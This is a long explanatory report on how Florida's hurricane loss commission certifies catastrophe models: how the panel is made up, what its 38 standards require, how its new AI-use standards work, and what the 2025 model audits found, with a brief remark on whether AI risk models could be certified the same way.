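# How insurance regulators certify catastrophe models, and whether AI risk models could be certified the same way

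## What catastrophe models are and why regulators check them

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters, such as hurricanes, earthquakes or wildfires, and estimates the insured losses each would cause. Insurers use the results to set premiums, decide how much reinsurance to buy (insurance for insurers against very large losses) and judge how much capital they need to survive a bad year. Specialist firms build most of the widely used models and treat much of their content as a trade secret.

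Because the law regulates both premiums and capital, some public bodies review the models before insurers may rely on them. Certification is a public body's formal finding that a model meets its standards. The practice began with hurricane models in Florida in the 1990s and has since spread to other hazards and places. It also raises the question of whether a similar regime could vet the risk models that people use to estimate catastrophic harm from AI. The same question applies to AI hazard proxies, which are safe, measurable tasks whose results people take as a sign of how much real harm a system could enable.

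### Why past claims mislead

A car insurer hardly needs a simulation because it sees many collisions every year, and its recent claims are a fair guide to future ones. Hurricanes are too infrequent for past claims to give a stable average, and the property in their path changes between storms. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, makes both points in a primer attached to its *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 13, 2025, Minutes* (2025). Past claims understate the risk if they come from a quiet period and may overstate it if they include a recent large storm.

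Hurricane Andrew, which struck south of Miami on 24 August 1992, showed how large the error could be. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) puts the insured loss at $15.5 billion, nearly four times that of Hurricane Hugo in 1989, which had been the costliest hurricane for insurers. It cites a report by the rating agency A. M. Best that many weather experts before 1992 believed even the worst US hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion. Insurers assumed an even lower maximum, about $7 billion according to Insurance & Technology, partly because Hugo's $4 billion loss had falsely reassured them.

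Two trends had hidden the danger. Few hurricanes had hit Florida for about twenty years, and in that time people had moved to the coast and built there. According to Lecomte and Gahagan, the population of Florida's coastal counties grew from 7.7 million to 10.5 million between 1980 and 1993, and the value of insured coastal property rose from $333 billion to $872 billion. The claims record therefore came from a few storms that hit when the coast had fewer people and much less insured property.

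Insurers' methods did not correct for this. Many estimated their possible losses with rules of thumb based on premiums, according to Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022). If an insurer had charged too little for the risk, a loss estimate scaled to its premiums would also be too low. Others pinned their policies on a map and estimated losses as a percentage of the total insured value, a percentage that PropertyCasualty360 (2012) describes as arbitrary.

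Nine insurers became insolvent as a direct result of the storm. A tenth failed because it could not pay its share of the levy that Florida's guaranty fund raised to cover the first nine. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) gives higher counts of at least 11 from official sources and at least 16 from an industry institute that counted failures across 1992 and 1993. Even the country's largest home insurer, State Farm Fire & Casualty, lost $4 billion and survived only because its parent company put in emergency capital, according to Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997).

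Catastrophe models already existed, but few insurers relied on them. Karen Clark had founded the first modelling company, Applied Insurance Research, in 1987. Within hours of landfall, the firm estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. Insurers who worked from historical data did not believe the estimate. The final losses were even higher, and the industry quickly adopted the models.

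Andrew was a narrower test than that story suggests. The storm had already happened, so the $13 billion estimate depended on how well the model turned a known storm into damage and dollar losses. It didn't test the model's estimate of how often such storms occur, which is harder to know and which premiums and capital depend on. Lecomte and Gahagan, writing six years later, still called the models "unproven". Clark had an argument about frequency but could not yet have demonstrated it. In *Hurricane Andrew’s Message to Insurers*, Clark (November 1992) pointed out that Andrew's winds had been nearly identical to Hugo's three years before, but the storms hit different places. Dade County alone had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina, where Hugo came ashore. Clark told insurers to expect multi-billion-dollar hurricane losses every few years.

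### From simulated storm to insured loss

Clark told Claims Journal in *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017) that the models have had the same structure since before Andrew, although they have become far more detailed. A calculation has the following steps.

A catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of simulated events. The developer combines the historical record, which for US hurricanes goes back to about 1900, with what scientists know of the physics to generate thousands of plausible storms, including many unlike any on record. Each storm has a size, strength, path and yearly rate, which is the average number of times it should occur per year. A rate of 0.01 means once a century on average.

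For each event, the model then calculates how strong the hazard is at every site in its path. For a hurricane, this is the wind speed at each address, adjusted for the local terrain. For a flood, it might be the water depth.

The next component is the vulnerability function, a curve that converts the strength of the hazard into expected damage. Timber and concrete houses have different curves, and so do two timber houses if one has a stronger connection between roof and walls. The function gives average damage with a spread around it, because the same wind seldom damages two similar houses equally.

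To apply these curves, the model needs the insurer's data on each building's location, construction and replacement cost. If an entry is missing, the model uses a default, such as a typical construction date for the area, which makes the result less certain. Finally, the model applies the terms of each policy to convert damage into insured loss.

For example, a house is insured for $300,000, and a simulated storm brings a gust of 130 miles per hour to its address. If the curve for houses of its type gives 20% damage at that speed, the damage is $60,000. With a deductible of 2% of the insured value, or $6,000, the insurer pays $54,000. The model repeats this calculation for every insured building and every storm in the catalogue, then adds up the insurer's losses for each storm. The result is a table that lists each storm with its yearly rate and the insurer's total loss.

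### Reading the output

An invented catalogue with only three events is enough to show how insurers and regulators read such a table.

| Event | Yearly rate | Insured loss | Rate × loss | Yearly rate of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | $100m | $2.0m | 0.031 |
| B | 0.008 | $400m | $3.2m | 0.011 |
| C | 0.003 | $900m | $2.7m | 0.003 |

The modeled average yearly loss is the sum of each rate times its loss: 2.0 + 3.2 + 2.7 = $7.9 million. The loss cost is this average divided by the value of the insured property. If the insurer covers $5 billion of property, the loss cost is $1.58 per $1,000, and the owner of a $300,000 house with average risk should contribute about $474 a year towards catastrophe losses, before expenses and profit.

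The same table shows why claims records are an unreliable way to estimate average catastrophe losses. NAIC's *Catastrophe Models Property* (2025) warns that even a 20-year average may not represent the true risk. The three events in the table have a combined rate of 0.031 a year, so the chance that none occurs in 20 years is e^(−0.62), or about 54%. In that case, an insurer with careful records for all 20 years would calculate an average catastrophe loss of zero. If event C occurred in those years, the average would be at least $45 million, nearly six times the true average.

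The capital an insurer needs depends more on the bad years than on the average. The last column of the table adds up the rates from the bottom. A loss of at least $400 million comes from B or C, so its rate is 0.008 + 0.003 = 0.011. A rate r corresponds to a yearly probability of 1 − e^(−r), which is almost equal to r when r is this small. The yearly chance of a loss of at least $100 million is therefore about 3.1%, of at least $400 million 1.1%, and of at least $900 million 0.3%. An exceedance curve plots loss size against the probability of a larger loss.

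To find the 1-in-200 loss, look for the smallest amount that losses will exceed with a probability of no more than 0.5% a year. The amount cannot be $100 million, because the chance of a bigger loss than that is 1.1%. At $400 million the chance of a bigger loss, which only event C would bring, is 0.3%. The 1-in-200 loss is $400 million. (With three events the curve falls in steps, so the 1-in-100 loss is $400 million too; with thousands of events it is nearly smooth.)

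Insurers call such a figure a probable maximum loss, meaning a loss that the model estimates has a stated chance, such as 1 in 100, of being exceeded in any year. The name is misleading because losses can be higher; Event C, for example, would cost more than twice as much. The term "1-in-200" is also misleading, because the chance is present every year and two such years can come in a row. The curve can describe either the loss from the largest single event of a year or the year's total loss. In this example both give $400 million, because two of the events rarely fall in the same year.

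Now suppose the true rate of event C is 0.006 instead of 0.003. The average yearly loss rises by about a third, to $10.6 million. The chance of a $900 million loss is now 0.6%, above the 0.5% threshold, so the 1-in-200 loss jumps from $400 million to $900 million. Records since 1900 could not show which rate is right, because at either rate the most likely number of such events over the whole period is zero. Someone has to choose a rate using physics, statistics and judgement, and a great deal of money depends on the choice.

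### What depends on the answer

The first public decision that depends on these models is whether premiums are lawful. Florida's regulator, for example, checks that rates are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The modelled loss cost supplies the catastrophe part of the premium, so an insurer that wants a rate increase has a motive to prefer a model that produces a higher loss cost.

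The other decision is whether an insurer holds enough capital to pay its policyholders after a disaster. US regulators use modelled 1-in-100 losses for hurricanes and earthquakes in their capital formula, and European rules set the threshold at 1 in 200. Capital is expensive to hold, so here the insurer would prefer a low loss estimate.

An insurer can want both at once, and the two aims don't have to conflict. If the rate of event A in the example doubles to 0.04, the average yearly loss rises to $9.9 million while the 1-in-200 loss stays at $400 million. The insurer could then justify higher premiums without having to hold more capital for the 1-in-200 year.

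Insurers have plenty of room to choose the loss estimates they prefer. Insurance Journal's 2026 retrospective gives three leading developers' estimates of the insured loss if Hurricane Andrew followed the same track today. Two put it at roughly $100 billion and the third at $70 billion, even though all three were modeling the same storm. NAIC observes that such differences often lead companies to use the settings that best suit their business, adjust the output or blend several models. Some of these choices are sensible, since an insurer may know its own buildings better than a developer does. But a regulator who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether an adjustment is well founded or merely suits the insurer, and NAIC concedes that state regulators do not always have the expertise to confirm or contradict a model's results.

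Insurance Europe's *Internal models* (2018), which presents the views of seven large reinsurers, calls fears of a "race to the bottom" in capital requirements unfounded, because supervisors must approve each model and every major change to it, and because smaller changes have raised requirements as well as lowered them. Much of that defence depends on how well supervisors review the models and major changes.

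Regulators have set up that review in different ways. Under Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rulebook, and Britain's version of it, an insurer may use its own risk model, called an internal model, to calculate its required capital if its supervisor gives permission. This Solvency Capital Requirement is the capital an insurer must hold to survive a year's losses with 99.5% probability.

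California long required insurers to base the overall level of their wildfire rates on past losses. In December 2024, it began allowing them to use catastrophe models for that purpose. Its insurance department reviews the models through a procedure called the Pre-Application Required Information Determination, or PRID.

Florida's system is the oldest of the three. The state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (the Florida Commission) in 1995 as an independent panel of experts. Insurers who use a model to support their home insurance rates for hurricane risk must choose one that the panel has accepted, and they may not adjust it (Florida Commission, *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities*, 2025). The Florida Commission calls a model that passes "acceptable", though developers advertise these models as "certified".

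## Setting up the certifying body and writing its standards

When Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission in 1995, it decided who would judge the models, who would pay for the work and how far the judgement would bind insurers. Those decisions are in section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*. The legislature left the content of the standards to the Commission, which has revised its hurricane standards 21 times since first adopting them in June 1996.

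### Who sits on the panel

The panel has twelve seats. Members receive travel expenses but no pay.

| Seats | Who holds them | Route to the seat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The state's insurance consumer advocate; the head of operations at the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund; the head of Citizens Property Insurance Corporation; the director of emergency management; the actuary on the Catastrophe Fund's advisory council | Comes with the post |
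| 1 | An actuary who handles property rate filings at the state insurance regulator | The regulator's director appoints |
| 5 | An actuary from a home insurer with at least 1% of the state's premiums; university experts in insurance finance, statistics, computer system design and meteorology | The state's Chief Financial Officer appoints |
| 1 | A university structural engineer who specialises in protecting buildings from wind | The Governor appoints |

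The Catastrophe Fund is a state reinsurer that covers part of insurers' hurricane losses, and Citizens is the state's insurer of last resort. Five of the twelve members come from bodies that use model results (the regulator, Citizens, a private insurer, the Catastrophe Fund and its advisory council), and no seat goes to a modelling firm.

Keeping all users of the models off the panel would exclude people who know how insurers apply them. The Florida Commission accepts in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* that general conflicts of interest come with this kind of expertise. Members have to stand aside only if they, a relative, a business associate or an employer would directly gain or lose money from the vote.

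The engineer's seat dates from 2013. For its first eighteen years, the panel judged vulnerability functions without a seat reserved for a structural engineer.

### Independence, money and legal force

The Florida Commission is administratively part of the State Board of Administration, which runs the Catastrophe Fund. The Board's trustees are the Governor, the Attorney General and the Chief Financial Officer. By law, the Commission acts independently and the Board has no governing authority over it. But the Board picks the Commission's chair each year, approves its budget and supplies its staff.

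The Catastrophe Fund pays for the panel's work as part of its running costs, so the panel does not depend on fees from the firms whose models it judges. However, its funding still comes from a user of those models, since the State Board of Administration must, as far as feasible, apply the panel's findings when it sets the premiums that insurers pay to the fund.

The findings also bind private insurers. In a rate filing, an insurer "shall employ and may not modify or adjust" the methods and models that the panel has found accurate or reliable. Insurers therefore lose most of the freedom they have elsewhere to adjust or blend models, but they can still choose the accepted model whose loss costs suit them. Six developers have had hurricane models accepted under the 2023 standards. The rule for flood insurance is looser, because an insurer may file a straight average of several models' results.

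The state's Office of Insurance Regulation and its parent body keep the power to set rates; the panel does not have it. The statute also allows disputes over how an insurer applied the panel's standards, for instance if it entered the wrong building data into an accepted model.

Florida's administrative procedure act does not apply to the panel's standards because they are not final agency action in law. The panel can change them without the formal rulemaking that binds most state agencies, so frequent revision is practical. But developers and consumer groups lose the usual legal route for challenging an agency's rule. The statute also shields panel members from lawsuits over their work.

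### Separate auditors and a ban on private contact

Panel members have other jobs and cannot read a developer's code line by line, so a Professional Team of paid contractors does the detailed checking at the developer's premises. In November 2025 the team had eleven experts, three in meteorology and two each in statistics, building vulnerability, actuarial science and computing. Staff of the State Board of Administration select them, considering their credentials, fees, availability and freedom from conflicts of interest.

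The team reports whether it could verify that a model complies with each standard. The Florida Commission does not allow the team to give an opinion on whether a model, or any part of one, is appropriate. The Commission's members decide that by public vote.

The rules also restrict who may talk to whom:

- Members may not contact developers or the Professional Team directly, except when they join an on-site visit.
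- Developers may not contact members or the team directly.
- Team members may not contact developers or panel members directly.

Messages go through the agency's staff instead. Under Florida's open-meetings law, any exchange between two members about a matter the panel may act on counts as a meeting, which must be open to the public, with advance notice and a record. (The law makes an exception for trade secrets.) These rules make it harder for a developer to lobby a member quietly, and they keep any one member from gaining influence through private information.

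The contact bans also concentrate a good deal of influence in the staff, who hire the auditors, schedule the reviews and carry the messages. The staff members whom the Florida Commission listed in 2025 all work at the Catastrophe Fund. A founder who copied the bans would need to consider whether the staff should work for an organization that uses the models, as the Fund does.

### Five empty seats

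On 1 November 2025, all five seats that the Chief Financial Officer fills on the Florida Commission were vacant. This left the Commission without an industry actuary or university experts in insurance finance, statistics, computer system design and meteorology. The five seats were still vacant on the Commission's member list of 25 August 2026.

The five seats that Florida's Chief Financial Officer appoints became vacant in the first half of 2025. On 30 January, the Florida Commission's *Commission Members* (2025) still named a statistician as chair, an industry actuary as vice chair and an expert in insurance finance. By 22 May, the list showed all five seats empty. The likely cause is a statutory rule that these members serve only until the term of the Chief Financial Officer who appointed them ends, and that office changed hands in 2025. One political departure can therefore empty five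 seats at once, including most of those reserved for academics. Staggered fixed terms would avoid this.

A quorum is seven members, a majority of the full twelve. Only seven seats were filled, so every remaining member had to attend, in person or remotely, for the panel to vote. With seven present, four votes are enough to pass a motion.

The Florida Commission continued its work anyway. Its *Agenda* (2025) for 11–13 June began with the election of a presiding chair, followed by the review of a hurricane model from Karen Clark & Company. In October, the commission met to adopt the new standards. Its *Agenda* (2025) for that meeting lists the insurance consumer advocate as chair of the committee on statistical standards and the Catastrophe Fund's chief operating officer as chair of the committee on computing standards.

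None of this shows that the 2025 standards are worse than earlier ones. The Professional Team helps the committees draft the standards, and seven of its eleven experts work in meteorology, statistics or computing. But the system was designed to rely on panel members who could question the auditors' work in those fields, and the auditors are not allowed to judge whether a model is appropriate. The panel makes that judgement. Two actuaries and a structural engineer hold expert seats on it, but the seats for the other three fields are empty.

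### The 38 standards

The 2025 hurricane standards come in six groups. Computing has the most.

| Group | Number of standards | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| General (G) | 4 | The model as a whole, the developer's staff and the paperwork |
| Meteorological (M) | 6 | How often storms occur, how strong they are and how their winds behave |
| Statistical (S) | 6 | Fit to past data, sensitivity analysis and uncertainty analysis |
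| Vulnerability (V) | 4 | Damage to buildings and contents, and the cost of losing the use of a home |
| Actuarial (A) | 8 | The step from damage to insured loss, including deductibles and policy limits |
| Computer/Information (CI) | 10 | Design, testing, upkeep and security of the software |

Each standard opens with one or more requirements and a statement of purpose. Most then list disclosures, which are written answers the developer must give, normally in public. Audit items list what the Professional Team will examine. On the forms, every developer reports the same quantities in the same layout, often for the same set of insured buildings, so that reviewers can compare models. This arrangement dates from 2003, when the panel broke up several long questionnaires and attached each question to the relevant standard.

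Standard M-1 shows how the parts work together. It governs the record of past hurricanes behind a model's storm rates.

M-1 requires the developer to choose one of three versions of the hurricane record, which are the Reference Hurricane Set, a version with the developer's own adjustments, and a climate-adjusted version. The Reference Hurricane Set covers hurricanes from 1900 to 2024 and uses data from HURDAT2, the US government's database of storm tracks. The developer must justify the choice and use the chosen record to validate the model's yearly storm frequencies. The stated purpose is to obtain the developer's "most appropriate interpretation" of history, so the panel expects that developers may interpret the same record differently.

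Suppose a developer concludes that a 1920s storm, listed in the reference set as category 3 on the five-step scale of hurricane winds, was actually a category 4. The developer must disclose which HURDAT2 release it used, describe the change and justify it from current scientific literature. It then fills in Form M-1, which gives yearly occurrence rates, Form M-4, which gives the probability and frequency of hurricanes that make landfall in Florida, and Form A-2, which gives statewide insured losses from the same storms. A qualified meteorologist, either on the developer's staff or a consultant, signs a certificate that the model meets all six meteorological standards and that nobody has biased their opinion.

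At the audit, the Professional Team compares the number of storms in each category with the reference set and investigates any storm the developer has moved to a different category. It also examines a plot of the developer's landfall intensities against the reference values, and the average difference between them. These would show if a developer had slightly raised the intensities of many storms, even if each change had a plausible explanation.

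Moving even one storm from category 3 to category 4 can noticeably change a model's estimated losses. The reference set spans 125 years, so the move lowers the rate of category 3 landfalls by 1/125 = 0.008 a year and raises the category 4 rate by the same amount. In the invented three-event catalogue above, shifting a rate of 0.008 from event A to event B would raise the average yearly loss by 30%, from $7.9 million to $10.3 million. The effect in a real model would usually be much smaller, because the developer fits smooth distributions to many storms.

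M-1 sets no limit on how many storms a developer may move or how large the average difference may be. It requires a justification, and the members decide whether the justification is good enough. A numerical limit would be easier to enforce, but it could also force a developer to keep an error in the historical record.

### What "accurate" means

Under the statute, the Florida Commission decides whether models are "accurate or reliable". The statute defines neither word, and the Commission has supplied its own definitions. A model is accurate if it meets the standards the Commission adopted to ensure scientifically acceptable loss projections. The Commission adds that accuracy "cannot necessarily mean" that a model conforms exactly to known facts, because that would contradict the nature of modelling. A model is reliable if repeated use gives statistically similar results "without inherent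 or known bias".

The first definition is partly circular. Under it, a model is accurate if it meets the standards, but one of those standards, G-1, requires the model to project "accurate and reliable" loss costs and probable maximum losses. In practice, the meaning of "accurate" has to come from the other requirements.

The panel had a good reason not to define accuracy as agreement with the facts. The historical record is too short to check a model's estimate of a 1-in-100 loss, and a test no reviewer could carry out would be useless as a condition of approval. But reviewers can check whether a developer used the current storm data, justified any departures from it and tested its code. They can also compare the model's results with losses from past hurricanes, as one of the statistical standards requires.

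Certification can therefore show only that, on the evidence reviewers examined, a particular version of a model met the requirements as of a particular date. It cannot establish that the model's loss figures are right. Two certified models could disagree as widely as leading developers do about losses from a repeat of Hurricane Andrew, and both could still meet the definition of "accurate".

Reliability is at least partly easier to test than bias, because a reviewer can rerun the model and compare the results. A reviewer can confirm that nobody has found a bias, but an undiscovered one would appear in every run and leave the results consistent.

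The panel sometimes puts its claim more strongly. One of its formal findings is that an accepted model "will produce accurate and reliable" results for all of Florida, given current data and research. A homeowner who read that finding without the definitions would probably take it as a promise that the numbers are right.

Under the statute, the panel must consider methods with the potential to improve loss projections. The panel takes this to mean improving on the methods insurers used in rate filings before it existed. A model can clearly improve on those methods and still be wrong by tens of billions of dollars.

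### Revising the standards and adding flood

If accuracy means meeting the standards, the panel has to update the standards as the science advances. It revised them every year until 2009, when the legislature began requiring a revision in every odd-numbered year. The latest hurricane standards date from 28 October 2025, and the next are due in 2027. In 2025 the panel added three standards and marked 31 of the other 35 as significantly revised, although one substantive change to a disclosure, form or audit item is enough for that label.

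Committees of panel members draft the standards in public workshops, where anyone may comment, including developers, insurers and regulators. The full panel then votes on each group of standards. An outsider who wants a change must submit the exact wording at least ten business days before the meeting, with a short statement of the problem it would solve. Developers therefore help write the rules that will bind them, but in front of their competitors. Requiring exact wording saves the panel time and probably favours firms with staff who know the standards well.

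Reviews of individual models can also lead to new disclosure requirements. If the panel wants one developer to publish more about some part of its model, it must add that requirement to the standards and apply it to every developer. Otherwise the first developer asked would have to reveal more than its rivals.

The standards for flood models came later. In 2014, the legislature let authorised insurers in Florida sell flood cover and gave the panel until July 2017 to adopt the standards. A committee met monthly and published a discussion draft in December 2015. The panel then gathered comments during visits to developers and refined the draft in further committee meetings. It adopted the standards in June 2017, about two weeks before the deadline.

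The flood standards have seven groups, with the additional group covering inland flooding from rivers, lakes and surface water. The law requires a revision at least every four years. The panel reviews flood models separately from hurricane models, so a developer can pass for one hazard and fail for the other. Some flood tests have been slow to arrive. For example, the panel plans to develop a form for sensitivity and uncertainty analysis, like the one it uses for hurricanes, for the 2029 flood standards, twelve years after the first set.

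### New standards for AI inside the models

Two of the three standards added in 2025 deal with developers' use of AI. The third, CI-1, requires developers to trace each model requirement to particular code and tests. The Florida Commission defines AI as machine learning models "for processing and generating text, code, data, images, audio, or video". This definition clearly covers a language model that writes code, but it is less clear whether it covers a simple learning algorithm that fits a damage curve to claims data.

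Standard G-3 applies to AI used in the meteorological, vulnerability and actuarial parts of a model. The developer must document its policy on AI and say whether each system is in-house, proprietary or open source. It must also document what it uses AI for, how it collected the data, how it trained and ran the system, and how it measured how well the system worked. The Professional Team reviews these documents.

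G-3 requires measures of effectiveness but lets the developer choose them, and it sets no threshold that the results must meet. It also has no disclosures, so it does not itself require the developer to publish anything about its AI.

Standard CI-2 covers AI that helps engineers build the software, and its demands are more detailed. The developer must keep a written policy with guidelines on nine matters, including:

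- acceptable and prohibited uses of AI;
- quality checks or tests to catch erroneous output;
- data security and the handling of data;
- the people accountable for AI and the people who oversee it;
- immediate reporting of malfunctions, misuse or breaches.

The developer must also review the policy regularly and train its staff on it. CI-2 requires one disclosure, a description of how the developer uses AI in software engineering. In private, the Professional Team examines much more, including the learning algorithms, training data, test data and checks on output.

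CI-2 has no pass mark either, because it requires checks for errors but sets no acceptable error rate. The text also imposes a duty to report malfunctions without specifying who must receive the reports. A developer could apparently comply by having its engineers report malfunctions only to their own managers and not to the Florida Commission.

AI components must also satisfy the other standards. If a developer uses machine learning to simulate wind, the results still have to pass the meteorological and statistical standards. Standard CI-7 requires people other than the original developers to carry out some of the tests, and requires the developer to state whether two runs with identical inputs give identical losses.

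Those safeguards catch some failures better than others. A machine learning system can reproduce the storms in its training data very well but perform badly on storms unlike them, which determine a probable maximum loss. Comparing its results with past hurricanes would not reveal the problem if the system had trained on the same hurricanes. The documents that G-3 requires should let an auditor notice the overlap, but G-3 does not require the developer to test the system on storms outside its training data.

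Documentation may still be a sensible first step, since the panel can hardly set a threshold before it knows what developers are doing. The Florida Commission's *Notice of Meeting/Workshop Hearing* lists potential uses of AI on the agenda for a public meeting on 6 January 2026. The panel's next scheduled revision, in 2027, would be its first regular chance to turn what it learns into a test.

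## Reviewing a model, from submission to expiry

Each time Florida revises its standards, developers take their hurricane models through the same stages. These are a written submission, a check of that document for gaps, an audit at the developer's premises, a closed session on trade secrets and a public vote. The Florida Commission gives this calendar for the current cycle in its 2025 *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities*:

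| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Panel adopts the standards |
| 1 November 2026 | Deadline for developers to notify the panel and submit |
| January 2027 | Panel meets to check the submissions |
| January to April 2027 | Auditors visit developers |
| April to May 2027 | Auditors return where necessary |
| May to July 2027 | Panel votes on each model |
| 1 November 2029 | Acceptance expires |

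The submission deadline fell on a Sunday, so under the panel's rules developers had until Monday 2 November. The chair can allow more time in an emergency beyond the developer's control.

In the previous cycle, Impact Forecasting, the catastrophe modelling business of the insurance broker Aon, submitted version 3.0 of its Florida hurricane model on 4 November 2024. The panel checked the submission on 3 January 2025, and five members of the Professional Team audited the model from 22 to 25 April against the 35 standards of 2023. The panel scheduled its own review for June and accepted the model.

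### The written submission

The review begins when the developer sends a notification letter. The letter identifies the model version and every software platform it runs on, explains any caveats the developer's experts attached to their certificates, and confirms that the model is ready for the auditors.

The submission contains a response to every standard, disclosure and form. For each standard, the developer has to explain how the model complies, not just restate the standard and claim to meet it. The explanation may refer to trade secrets that the developer will show the auditors later. But the panel wrote the disclosures so that developers could answer them without revealing trade secrets, and a promise to show the auditors something does not count as an answer.

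The submission includes seven signed certificates, one for each of the six groups of standards and one for the editing. Under the 2025 standards, the engineer who signs for vulnerability must hold a Florida licence. The signatures have some practical use because the auditors can question the people who signed. At Impact Forecasting, they asked the statistician about his review of the statistical chapter and asked the actuary how she had concluded that the results were actuarially sound.

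After accepting a model, the panel publishes the final submission on its website. Anyone can request the original version under Florida's public records law, so an outsider can see what the developer changed during the review.

### Deficiencies and issues

The Professional Team reads each submission first, then works with the panel's staff to draft two lists for the January meeting. One contains deficiencies, where required documentation is missing, unclear or contradictory. The other contains issues, which are questions about how the model works or whether its theory is sound.

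A developer must correct deficiencies in its public document by a date the panel sets. It answers issues in person, to the auditors during their visit and to the panel at the final meeting. The panel amends the lists of deficiencies and issues and votes on whether the review should continue. If a developer misses the correction deadline, the review ends, and the developer cannot apply again until after the next revision of the standards.

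The deficiencies in the 2025 audits were modest. The Florida Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Impact Forecasting lists one, a table of storm rates with empty cells. The Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on the model from Verisk, the successor to Clark's Applied Insurance Research, lists three omissions: the analyses of Hurricanes Irma and Michael, part of an answer about vulnerability, and the total number of vulnerability functions. The Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, which university researchers run from Florida International University, lists four deficiencies: two missing explanations of the assumptions behind forms, a missing response, and a missing definition.

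All eight were gaps in the paperwork, and the developers filled them on time. This stage completes the public record but does not test whether the numbers are right.

The panel also raised an issue in January 2025 about whether and how developers used AI. Impact Forecasting told the auditors that it had not used AI to develop the model. It was experimenting with an internal generative tool and used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to document data. The panel now asks every developer similar questions under the two AI standards, G-3 and CI-2, which it adopted in October.

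### At the developer's premises

Staff give each developer at least two months' notice of an audit. The Professional Team then sends a letter with questions specific to that submission, 32 of them in Impact Forecasting's case. The developer can ask for one conference call to clarify the questions. The panel also suggests that the developer audit itself before the visit.

The three audits lasted between three and five days. In the main visit, 48 people took part for Verisk, including three outside reviewers, alongside five auditors and an observer. Someone responsible for each component has to be available. The auditors may inspect code, data and trade secrets. They also supervise live runs of the model, to guard against a developer recalibrating it just to produce the results the developer wants.

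When the panel has accepted an earlier version, the auditors concentrate on the changes and check only selected parts of the rest. This makes a four-day audit feasible, but an error in unchanged code could survive several reviews if no auditor checks that part.

Panel members may attend audits as observers and question the developer in separate meetings. A member from Citizens attended the Impact Forecasting and Verisk audits. The state regulator's actuary also attended Verisk's.

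For each standard, the auditors decide whether they can verify that the model complies. If they find a fault, they may comment on the developer's proposed correction, but they may not tell the developer how to fix it. Otherwise, they would be checking their own work. This restriction can slow the review, since a developer may have to try more than one solution.

If the developer corrects the fault during the visit, the auditors check the correction there. Otherwise it has seven days after the visit to request another review and up to sixty days from that request to submit revised documents. A developer that disagrees with the auditors can take the dispute to the panel, which makes the final decision. It can also withdraw, but then it has to wait for the next revision of the standards.

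The auditors give the developer a draft of their report before they leave. The developer can correct factual errors and remove trade secrets. If the two sides cannot agree on a fact, the disputed passage begins "In the opinion of the Professional Team". The final version must explain any disagreement among the auditors.

### What the 2025 audits found

While finalising the submission, Impact Forecasting's staff noticed odd losses for contents and for the cost of losing the use of a home. They traced the problem to an error in the code for Chance of Loss, a parameter introduced in version 3.0 that gives the probability that a property suffers any loss in a given wind. The auditors compared the old and new code and reviewed the tests of the correction, which also covered related problems.

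The firm found a second error while working through the auditors' letter, in which they asked why a form on storm protection for buildings differed from the accepted model's version. Someone had copied values incorrectly into an earlier form, and the mistake had carried over into this one. It affected the figures for masonry buildings with protective features. The firm agreed to automate the formatting so that staff would no longer copy the values by hand, and to run its checks on the finished forms.

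The 2023 standards already required most meteorological, statistical and actuarial forms to be produced automatically, but not the vulnerability forms, where this error occurred.

Many of the other questions were about results that looked strange. For wood-framed houses, the expected loss had fallen by 48% in one ZIP Code (a US postal area) in Monroe County and risen by 123.7% in another in Hillsborough County. The firm attributed the fall mainly to a lower wind hazard, and the rise to changes in both hazard and vulnerability. The auditors compared the old and new damage curves for both places.

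They also asked why wood-framed houses had lower loss costs than masonry houses in several counties, when masonry normally withstands wind better. This happened because the insured masonry houses were older in some of those counties, and the two groups also differed in their roofs, window protection and location. The standard requires masonry houses to have lower loss costs generally, other things being equal, so these results did not breach it.

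Readers of the Florida Commission's report can see what the auditors asked for, but often not the evidence that satisfied them. For example, the auditors asked Impact Forecasting who had peer-reviewed one of its statistical methods. The report records a discussion of the method and of how the firm filtered its claims data, but it does not name a reviewer. It also prints the auditors' tables for the number of insurers, policies and claims behind the damage curves, but leaves the cells blank and notes only that the team reviewed the figures.

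The auditors verified all 35 standards by the end of the visit, one of them partly on the basis of a promise to improve. They had discussed the need for better testing of research code, and the firm had shown them a written improvement plan with a timeline. The auditors can check on such plans at the next audit. In the 2025 letter, they asked about progress on improvements to communication and documentation that the 2023 audit had recorded.

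Verisk's audit took longer to settle. The firm had used the wrong set of historical storms to complete four forms, and it supplied corrected versions on 20 March, four days before the audit began. (Under the 2025 rules, a developer that corrects a material error less than fourteen days before a visit cannot have the affected standards verified at that visit.)

The auditors also questioned the order of steps in the Verisk model's surface wind calculation. They inspected the source code and found that it matched the firm's documentation, but this check did not establish whether the documented method was a good one.

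Travel schedules kept the team from reaching a consensus by 27 March, the planned end of the audit. The chair granted another day, and the review resumed online on 3 April. The auditors then asked Verisk to present the wind calculation to the panel in the closed session. Only panel members may judge whether the method is appropriate. The panel later accepted Verisk's model.

At Florida International University, the auditors questioned the model's assumption that every manufactured home is a single unit wide. The researchers replied that insurers' data rarely include a home's dimensions. They also said that a home twice the size and value should suffer about twice the damage, which leaves the damage ratio nearly unchanged.

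The auditors also asked why loss costs had fallen in Monroe County. The model assumes that owners retrofit older houses, for example with a new roof, and more houses had become old enough for this assumption to apply. The model therefore estimated less damage than before for houses built in 1992 and 1993, among others. Across Florida, this effect lowered average losses by 3.5% and offset most of the 4.2% increase from new storm data.

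The same model estimates repairs with price data from 2008. The auditors discussed the justification for using data that old and verified that the model met the relevant standard, but the Florida Commission's report does not say what the justification was. One possible justification is that a damage ratio divides the repair cost by the building's value, so general inflation largely cancels out if both use prices from the same year. But the old prices would still distort the ratio if the cost of roofing, for example, had risen faster than the cost of the rest of the house.

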